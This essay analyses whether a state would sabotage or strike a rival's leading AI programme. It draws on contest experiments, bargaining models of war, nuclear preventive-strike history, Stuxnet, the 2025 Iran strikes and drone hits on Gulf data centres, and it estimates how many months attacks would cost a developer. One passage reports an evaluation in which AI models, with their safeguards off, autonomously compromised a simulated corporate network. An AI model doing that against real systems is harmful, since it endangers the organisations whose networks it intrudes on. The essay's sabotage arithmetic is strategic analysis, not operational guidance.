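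Another 90 students played the same game but learned who had sabotaged them. They often retaliated in the next round, and attacks on a lone favourite fell to 56%. Underdogs attacked each other only 42% of the time, so it became clear that they preferred to attack the favourite. But in groups of three equals, naming the saboteurs did not reduce sabotage.

A later experiment by Gürtler, Münster and others, which Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, tested the two-round game. Players who were ahead before the final round suffered more sabotage, and people worked less in the first round because they expected this. Hiding the standings restored some of the effort. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied contests between two people and found that the better player again suffered more sabotage. Participants chose sabotage less often when they repeatedly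 faced the same opponent.

Judo provides a test outside the laboratory. Referees penalise fighters who obstruct an attack unfairly, for instance by kicking the opponent's arm to break a grip. Until 2009, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent the lowest score. The sport's governing body then abolished that score, so the opponent no longer gained anything from a first penalty. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009. The share of fighters without a penalty fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Lower-ranked fighters were more likely to commit these offences, and higher-ranked fighters were more likely to be the victims.

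The rise after the rule change is good evidence that people sabotage more when they have less to lose by it. The pattern by rank is harder to interpret, because referees also penalise excessive defence, and an outmatched fighter has to defend more.

Evidence from other sports gives some support to the idea that a large lead discourages small damage. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that players in Spanish football were generally less likely to be sent off when the goal difference was larger. In British horse racing, jockeys interfered with each other more when organisers gave the better horses extra weight to make races closer. But fouls are small acts of sabotage, and laggards in these sports cannot wipe out a large lead with a single blow, as they could in the case that matters most for AI.

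It may also matter who has fallen behind. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, found that favourites who were losing badly became more willing to play unfairly than losing underdogs did. A country that expected to lead and finds itself far behind may therefore be more dangerous than one that never expected to lead. But Hirsch and Grund (2026), in *Dirty Air, Dirty Play*, found that air pollution affects sabotage in tournaments mainly through players from weaker teams. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no sign that professional teams used sabotage to protect an early lead, or that trailing teams took more risks.

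### From contestants to states

Unlike students and athletes, states have no referee, so the main risk of attacking is that the victim will retaliate. In the Bonn experiment, the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage best when students knew who had attacked them, but a state that attacks covertly may hope to stay hidden. The students also had up to 30 rounds to take revenge, whereas a state that is behind may think the leader is about to win for good, and so have less to lose by making an enemy. But states can retaliate outside the contest, with sanctions or military force, and so can do far more harm than a student in a laboratory. Retaliation can also escalate. In an experiment by Bolle and colleagues that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, people who could answer each act of revenge with another sometimes ended up with the worst possible outcome.

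A larger difference is that everyone could lose in AI, whereas contest models always have a winner. Armstrong and colleagues' model, described above, includes this possibility. Combined with the illustration, its scale of enmity (at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) shows how much risk a laggard would accept. Suppose the laggard is 20 weeks behind and can set the leader back 20 weeks, and there is no risk of disaster unless the laggard attacks. The disaster could be a war, or an accident after the former leader drops its precautions to catch up.

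The attack is worthwhile if the risk of disaster it creates is below 5% at an enmity of 0.1, about 32% at 0.5, and 95% at 1. A laggard that would find its rival's victory tolerable therefore has good reason not to attack. But if the leader is reckless, an attack might lower the risk of disaster, and even a laggard with no hope of winning could want to stop the leader.

The motive for sabotage also depends on what second place is worth. Football leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking play. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found in *Sabotage in Tournaments* that teams attacked more but also committed much more sabotage, and scored about as many goals as before. If Bessent is right that nothing else matters once a rival pulls ahead in AI, the difference in value between first and second place is as large as it could be. If the contest continues without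 a finish line, as Anthropic expects, a laggard can still do well in second place and has less reason to take risks to avoid finishing there.

The value of second place can also change whom contestants sabotage. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* shows that when a contest offers several prizes instead of one, contestants aim more of their sabotage at weaker opponents. A country that mainly wants to be among the few with advanced AI would then have more to fear from the countries just behind it than from the leader. But some sabotage would probably remain even if rank brought no material reward. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, also covered in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, people on fixed pay still spent money to damage others' results and improve their own rank.

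## When a state would strike to stop a rival's AI programme

A contestant that only wants the prize attacks the leader when doing so improves its chance of winning. A state may also fear what the winner will do to it, which gives it a stronger motive to attack. That fear can cause a war that neither side wants, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is.

### A promise the leader cannot make

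The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why a state might fight a rival that is about to become much stronger. War is wasteful, so two states that agree on their chances of winning should both prefer a deal that divides the stakes according to those chances. One reason they may fail to reach such a deal is that they can't bind themselves to it. The rising state can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. Its rival may therefore fight now, while it still has a fair chance of winning.

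In a hypothetical example, two equally strong states are dividing stakes worth 100, of which 20 can be shared this year and 80 later. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning all 100 and loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each, compared with 50 from an equal split. But one state is rising, and by next year the other will have only a 10% chance of winning a war. If later bargains follow strength, the declining state will then get 8 of the remaining 80. Even if the rising state gives up all 20 this year, the declining state ends up with only 28. It therefore fights now, although both states would do better with an equal split.

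Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this kind of breakdown requires a large and rapid shift in power. The rising state can keep the peace only by conceding what it has at the time. In the example, war breaks out only if the declining state's chance of winning falls below 25%. If it fell to 40%, the declining state could expect 32 later, and conceding 8 to it now would keep the peace. The same large shift may not cause war if it takes many years, because the rising state can compensate the declining state for each year's small loss as it happens.

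A leader in AI would face this problem if its power were about to jump within months. It could offer its rival chips, access to its models or a share of the profits today, but whoever governed the country after the jump could stop providing them at any time. These models fit sabotage less well, because they assume that war settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage usually only delays the leader. After a six-month delay, the leader would still be heading for the same jump and would have a grievance against its rival.

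### What the attacker has to weigh

The following condition is an illustration, not a forecast. A state gains from striking when

(chance the strike works) × (chance the leader would use dominance to subjugate it) × (loss if that happened) > cost of striking

Suppose a state would lose 100 if it were subjugated, the chance of subjugation is 50%, and striking would lose it 30, including losses from retaliation. A strike with a 40% chance of working would reduce its expected loss by only 20, so it wouldn't be worth making. The chance would have to be above 60%. A strike works if the leader never gains dominance, which is hard to achieve with one attack. A strike that only delays the leader can still work if the laggard can use the time to catch up or reach a deal.

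The size of the lead affects the condition only indirectly, by changing its terms, and some of those changes favour a strike while others discourage it. A longer lead may bring the leader closer to dominance and leave its rival with less hope of catching up. But a leader that far ahead may also have more data centres, better defences and a greater ability to retaliate, and a strike would have to set it back further for the rival to draw level. If the technology gives nobody dominance, even a very long lead gives the rival no reason to strike out of fear.

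The cost probably varies most, because attacks range from a hidden intrusion to a missile strike. With the other figures unchanged, a strike can save at most 50:

| Kind of attack | Cost (invented) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion that the victim may never trace | 5 | 10% |
| Limited open strike | 30 | 60% |
| Strike that probably starts a major war | 60 | Never worthwhile |

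Karl Mueller makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the American research organisation RAND. Mueller writes that if an attack is cheap, a state has little reason not to try it, even when the chance of success is tiny.

The condition leaves out another motive: a rival may also strike because it fears that the leader's AI will escape everyone's control. If subjugation is the only danger, a strike that works half the time saves the rival 25, which is less than the 30 it loses by striking. If the rival also sees a 15% chance of an equally bad accident, the strike saves 32.5 and becomes worthwhile. Safety work that cut that chance to 5% would lower the saving to 27.5. Using a lead for safety work could therefore remove one reason to attack, provided the rival believed the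 work had succeeded.

### Dominance over a nuclear-armed state

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the chance of subjugation depends largely on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for this. The leader's military power would have to leap ahead suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. Its AI would also have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption that AI will meet both conditions from people who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and work out its implications without arguing for it themselves.

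Fearon, who returned to the subject in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks the assumption is probably wrong. The leader would have to destroy or disable all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or build a nearly perfect defence. An attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and make some choices at random to be less predictable. Even with a perfect missile shield, the leader would still be in danger from bombs delivered by other means.

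North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny fraction of its economic output, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the bigger and more skilful side tended to win a major war. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An economy made much larger by AI would not guarantee victory. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, were also sceptical that AI would end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack.

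The point about untested attacks is hard to answer, because a government that was 95% sure of disarming its rival would still face a one in 20 chance of losing cities. Fearon is less convincing about harm short of conquest. He admits he has no good reply to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he finds the idea fanciful, and he expects AI to make subversion worse. A state could also lose much of its influence to a far richer rival without any fighting. But these smaller losses give it less reason to strike. If the loss is 40 instead of 100, a strike that works 80% of the time saves only 16, about half of what the state would lose by striking. The leading state's own nuclear weapons also make it more dangerous to attack.

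All this restrains a government only if it shares Fearon's view. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close it really is or what it will do. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that whoever reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would gain lasting dominance became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. AGI usually means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about AGI's arrival, in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

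### How likely an attack is

If AI does promise dominance, Katzke and Futerman expect a race for it to carry a significant risk of war between great powers. They allow three exceptions: rivals may not understand what superintelligence would mean, the leader may keep its project secret (which they consider nearly impossible at the necessary scale), or rivals may believe they can still win. A large lead removes the last exception. A rival three months behind may prefer to keep racing, while one two years behind may have no way to stop the leader except to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that an attack is more likely because the attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyber or conventional weapons.

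RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examine the same danger through the factors that shape decisions about preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks whether AGI could tempt states to fight for its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarises its answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman take a similar view, since their argument also depends on rivals taking superintelligence seriously. The RAND researchers differ from them mostly on how often the necessary beliefs will coincide. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues titled a 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

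In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that a strike would work. Each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, too many for the other to hit without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The number of targets may matter less than it seems, because an attacker that wanted only to delay the largest training runs could leave most of the targets alone. The lack of a threshold is a bigger problem. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, would tie any threat of force to violations of well-defined safety standards. That would provide a threshold, but only if the rivals had first agreed on the standards.

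China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans do the pioneering work, copy the results and try to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

On this evidence, an open strike by either country on the other looks unlikely as long as the weaker side trusts its nuclear deterrent. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it takes little to attempt, so a state may try it even if the odds of success are poor.

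### Strikes that governments decided against

The United States faced a version of this choice from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that a good many American officers and officials took preventive war seriously, but President Truman did not attack. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs and had not assembled any of them. In 1949 a military review, the Harmon report, concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came in August 1949.

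In 1963 President Kennedy's administration studied ways to stop China's nuclear programme, including air strikes. Kennedy had Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, find out whether the Soviet leader Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department analysis the following year found that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of an attack, and in September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a successful strike on the plants they suspected might have left the real source of the bomb intact.

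In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans signalled their concern, China agreed to talks, and the Soviet Union did not attack. It remains unclear whether Moscow was serious or wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. China had already tested atomic and hydrogen bombs, so if a Soviet attack had missed even a few weapons, China could have destroyed Soviet cities in return.

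In each case the attacker would have faced serious consequences, and the attack might not have worked. The strikes that went ahead in peacetime, such as Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, hit countries without nuclear weapons.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Attacks or serious consideration of them were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. These are all signs of how badly a state expects its rival to behave, which suggests that the chance of subjugation matters a great deal. China and the United States fought each other in Korea and have divergent interests today, but only China is highly autocratic. If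 the pattern carries over to AI, an American attack on a leading China is more likely than the reverse.

The comparison is imperfect because the Americans in the 1940s and 1960s and the Soviets in 1969 were all ahead and wanted to hold back a rival that was catching up. With AI, the greater worry is an attack by the side that is behind. The closest parallel is the Soviet Union in 1945–49, when a hostile United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviets responded with spies and a crash programme of their own, while their army could threaten Western Europe. A state that is behind in AI but has another way to protect itself may likewise prefer catching up to attacking. But the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy the American programme, whereas China today has missiles and hackers that can reach American data centres.

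### When the United States is the laggard

Some American analysts have begun to consider what to do if China gets ahead. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes asks how AGI would affect the two countries' rivalry, without judging whether it will emerge. He doesn't think building it first would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. He also finds that AGI is the guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community, where it might never become one.

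Stokes's nine recommendations include a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against Chinese work on AGI, preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The study's summary and introduction do not mention military strikes.

The press focused on strikes. The Star's headline was *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), although its summary mentioned espionage and cyber options. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, reports that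 Stokes wants the government to plan for extreme measures, including bombing data centres, but that he warned this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins also writes that the study assumes AGI is inevitable, but the study's text contradicts this.

If the quotations are accurate, Stokes sees the same difference in consequences between covert sabotage and open bombing that the condition above depends on. An exercise is far from a decision to attack, and the study is a think tank's advice, not government policy. But Chinese planners can also read it, and it gives them a reason to protect their data centres before China is close to taking the lead.

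### Whether slowing down makes a strike less likely

A leader that slows down for safety work might seem less threatening. Powell's argument tends to support this, because a slower shift in power gives the two sides more time to adjust their bargain. The laggard can also use the time to catch up or find out whether its fears are justified. Brundage considers speed itself dangerous, because companies and countries in a fast race neglect safety and security, and a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

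Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, that the most dangerous time is a long and uncertain approach to AGI, in which states misjudge their rivals' progress. A slow approach also gives an attacker more time to find targets and prepare. A faster and more open race could be more stable, because states would know more clearly where they stood. But this case for speed also depends on openness, and in Kreps and colleagues' collection, the editors suggest that competition may make openness less likely.

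Both effects can occur together. In the earlier illustration, a strike with a 40% chance of success was not worth launching. Suppose the leader slows down, and the extra time lets its rival prepare a strike with an 80% chance of success. The strike is then worth launching unless the slowdown also cuts the chance of subjugation from 50% to below 37.5%.

But a state that could strike successfully today may still do better to wait. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the danger will disappear within six months, perhaps because the two sides reach a deal. If it doesn't disappear, the chance of subjugation is 75%, which keeps the overall chance at 50%. The expected losses, including the cost of any strike, are then:

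| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never strike | 50 |
| Strike now, with an 80% chance of success | 40 |
| Wait, then strike if necessary, still with an 80% chance | 30 |
| Wait, then strike if necessary, with only a 40% chance | 50 |

The rival does best to wait as long as a later strike would still have more than a 60% chance of working. A leader that slows down and stays within reach of an attack therefore gives its rival a reason to hold off. If the leader uses the pause to move its most important work out of reach, that reason weakens, and the rival may strike before the move is finished.

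The nuclear cases give some support to the more hopeful answer. The United States had about four years to attack the Soviet programme and more than a year to consider attacking China's, but it struck neither. However, it did not believe that either rival was about to gain dominance. These cases resemble a pause early in the AI race, when dominance is still years away, more than a pause just before superintelligence.

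## How far attacks set a programme back

A successful attack removes the leader's safety margin only if it delays the programme by more months than the leader can spare. The delay is how much later the leader reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack. The price of the wrecked buildings and chips and the time it takes to repair them are both poor guides to this delay.

Suppose a missile puts a data centre with 30% of a developer's chips out of action for a year. If progress is proportional to the number of working chips and the developer can move its work to the other 70%, the setback is 3.6 months. But if only the lost site was big enough to train the next model, the developer could lose the whole year.

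Attacks can also destroy data or models. The delay is then the time it takes to replace them, which is almost none if good copies exist elsewhere. Other attacks do most of their harm by making people distrust their own systems. A developer that suspects tampering may stop work to check everything, even if the intruder changed very little.

### Osirak and what Iraq did next

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Many American officials came to regard the raid as a clear success. Dick Cheney, who was defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making the job in Iraq easier.

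Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid had more mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, defends the Osirak raid and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. It argues that both programmes were delayed for much longer than technical problems alone would have caused. However, it judges the raids partly by what happened afterwards. The Gulf War and years of UN inspections in Iraq, and the civil war in Syria, would have held back a nuclear programme anyway. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq did not yet have a weapons programme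 to delay, it makes little sense to express Osirak's setback in months.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, found a mixed record on whether such attacks slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Some attacks caused delay by destroying a plant, others by making foreign suppliers more cautious. Several took place during wars, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the war.

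### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there.

David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration had internally estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that analyses inspectors' data, had concluded a year earlier that Stuxnet slowed the expansion of the Natanz enrichment plant but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that there was little evidence of serious damage, since Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the same period.

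Estimates of the delay caused by perhaps the best-studied cyberattack in history range from nothing to two years. They probably differ partly because some compare output with past output and others with planned output. A plant that produces as much as it did last year may still be far behind its plans.

Stuxnet also damaged trust. The failures looked like ordinary breakdowns, and Sanger's sources said the planners wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves. This kind of harm depends on secrecy, and much of it ended once security researchers identified the software in 2010.

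Later sabotage at Natanz may even have sped up Iran's programme. In April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, two days after a blackout at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Iran was also negotiating over a nuclear deal at the time, so the blackout was probably only part of the reason. The stock of 60% uranium it then built is the main reason the much heavier attacks of 2025 achieved less than they might have.

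### The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It hit Natanz and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States attacked Natanz, the Isfahan complex and the deeply buried plant at Fordow, where it used its largest conventional bomb in combat for the first time. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) describes how quickly officials began to disagree about the results.

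Within days of the strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early US intelligence assessment put the setback at only a few months, while President Trump said the programme had been obliterated. *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says* (Flaherty and Luna, 2025) reported that the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years and that its spokesman said it was nearer two. A year later, *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), an Israeli opinion piece, put the delay at three to five years. Slattery, Landay and Banco had reported for Reuters in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies broadly agreed on a much lower figure.

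| Who made the estimate | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | "Many years" |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, according to Slattery and colleagues | May 2026 | About six months |
| Ben-Yishai | June 2026 | Three to five years |

The six months is the difference between two estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Before the strikes the estimate was three to six months, and afterwards it was nine months to a year.

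Much of the disagreement is about whether to count the time Iran needs to rebuild its sites or the time it needs to make one bomb. US intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard said that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites, which may well be true. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for 10 bombs if enriched further, and inspectors do not know where all of it is. With that stock, Iran would not need to rebuild everything it had lost to make one bomb. Two more months of war in 2026 did not change the intelligence estimate, partly because American strikes concentrated on conventional forces. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of the programme, thinks the uranium is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

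The setback could still be longer than six months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the strikes had destroyed the plant that turns uranium into metal, a step Iran cannot skip. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. In his view, bombs can destroy know-how, though not knowledge.

The estimates also describe how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried, and neither attacker showed evidence that Iran had decided to try. By May 2026 some ten months had passed, and Iran still needed as long as before. If Iran had been about to rush to build a bomb in June 2025, it could have finished by the end of that year, so by this measure the attacks had already delayed it by well over a year. An AI leader would presumably be working at full speed both before and after an attack, so the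 six-month figure is the closer parallel.

Better estimates are unlikely soon. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (November 2026) says Iran still has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

### Data centres hit in the Gulf

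On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the new war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The strikes show what happens to a data centre after a hit, although the motive was not an AI lead.

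AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate data centres that back each other up. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they rely on the other zones in the region. The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

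Repairs have been slow. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported on 30 April that 37 services in the Emirates were still listed as disrupted. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that in September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will last at least nine months and probably longer.

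Most customers lost far less time than that. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, moved to another AWS region and restored its missing data from local copies. The ride-hailing company Careem and the food delivery service Talabat were also back within days, although a large bank's app was still down. Customers with no copy outside the region may have lost their data permanently.

The strikes seem to have had little effect on AI work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. No developer appears to have reported a delay to a frontier model. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Amazon could therefore absorb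 the loss of a few sites.

The repair times may overstate how long a leading AI developer would need. War continued for the first five weeks, and AWS was able to serve its customers from elsewhere during repairs. A developer waiting to train its next model would have more reason to hurry, but it would also have to replace many advanced chips, which are scarce.

### How long an AI developer would need to recover

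Frontier AI depends on a few very large sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes buildings that each hold tens of thousands of graphics processors at a fixed, known address. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls large training clusters "costly and slow to reconstitute" and warns that losing one could quickly become a strategic disadvantage.

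Few people have published estimates of how long recovery from an attack would take. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* recounts that the consultancy Gladstone AI learned of a failed attack on an AI data centre that would have put the whole site out of action for months had it succeeded. Brookings notes that a new site can wait years for a grid connection in some parts of the United States. A damaged site may be able to keep its existing connection, which could make rebuilding much faster. Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 processors, in 122 days in 2024, though it started with an existing factory building and had the chips it needed.

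Chip factories take much longer to replace than data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The owner of a destroyed data centre could outbid other customers for new chips. But if an attack destroyed the main chip factories, there would be no replacements to buy, and the shortage could last for years.

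Money is less of an obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Amazon's planned spending for 2026 is about 400 times that amount.

An AI programme has some strengths that a nuclear programme lacks. A developer can store copies of a finished model in several places, whereas Iran could not duplicate its uranium. It can also move chips from paying customers to research. Its staff would probably survive a cyberattack or a strike on a data centre, and they would remember how they trained the last model. But copies protect only what the developer has already made. Iran had done most of the work towards a bomb before it was bombed, while an AI leader that has yet to train its decisive model still needs working chips.

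Growth in computing power also reduces the damage. If a developer's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys half of it, the developer is back where it was 12 months earlier. If it then adds new chips as planned but never rebuilds the lost site, it is five months behind its planned computing power after a year, and just over two months behind after two years. Growth doesn't help if the attacker also hits the new sites, or if the decisive model is due within a few months.

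A six-month setback to the leader may also shorten its lead by less than six months, because a laggard that copies the leader's models would slow down too. If the laggard loses two months, the lead shrinks by four months.

Getting into a network is becoming easier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no defenders were watching and that a set-up error gave the models a head start. Easier access could make attacks more frequent, but it does not make each one more damaging. The developer may still have clean copies and be able to carry on within days.

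### A range for AI

These cases support rough ranges for how far sabotage would set back an AI programme, but none is a direct test, because nobody is known to have successfully sabotaged a frontier training programme.

| What the attack does | Plausible setback |
|---|---|
| The developer finds an intrusion early and has clean copies | Days to a few weeks |
| Tampering forces it to train a model again | One to four months |
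| It loses one of several large sites | One to six months |
| It loses the only site that could train its next model | Six to 12 months, perhaps more |
| It loses many sites, or the factories that make its chips | More than a year |

OpenAI's 11-day halt in September, which followed an accident, not an attack, gives some support for the lowest range. The range for retraining assumes that a large training run takes two or three months and that some of the work survives. Losing one of several sites sets the programme back one to six months if the site holds between a tenth and half of the developer's chips and stays shut for a year. The range for an irreplaceable site is based mainly on the Gulf repairs, and the range for chip factories on construction times.

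A single successful act of sabotage would probably set a leader back by one to nine months. Four months is a reasonable central guess, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Damage lasting years would take a campaign against many targets, which would be hard to tell apart from a war.

The earlier margin calculation assumed a nine-month setback, at the top of this range. If the setback is four months and the allowances for reserve and defence stay the same, a leader that starts 12 months ahead still has three months for safety work after a successful attack. A leader that starts seven months ahead has none, although it remains one month ahead of its rival.

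## Whether threats force the leader to race on or to spend its lead on defence

If one attack can cost about four months, a leader that is seven months ahead has good reason to worry about slowing down. Someone who thinks it can't slow down at all might argue as follows:

1. The threat of attack makes the lead unreliable, so the leader can't plan on months it may lose.
2. Racing on brings the leader to a point where an attack no longer works.
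3. Nothing else protects the leader as well as speed does.

On this view, each month of slower work exposes the leader to sabotage for another month. The claim about unreliable leads is largely right, but the claims about speed are much weaker.

### How much an unreliable lead proves

A lead can disappear through theft as well as sabotage, sometimes overnight. A leader that expects either would be rash to spend its whole lead on safety.

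Racing on doesn't make a lead reliable. If both sides move at the same speed, a seven-month lead stays at seven months, and an attack can still remove four of them. The leader benefits from racing because it still has all seven months when the attack comes. That is a reason to keep a larger reserve, but it is a reason never to slow down only if the lead is very short.

The objection also does not rule out precautions that cause little delay. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that AI safety campaigners' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A leader that worked 2% slower for a year would lose about a week of its lead. China might slow down as well, since its progress largely builds on America's, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project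 told 80,000 Hours. The argument for racing therefore applies mainly to pauses of several months.

### Whether speed leads to safety

A more capable AI might find weaknesses in its developer's networks before an intruder does, or help design better physical defences. It might also make its developer so powerful that nobody dares to attack. But the defences it designs can't stop a missile until someone builds them, and until then the leader's data centres remain at known locations.

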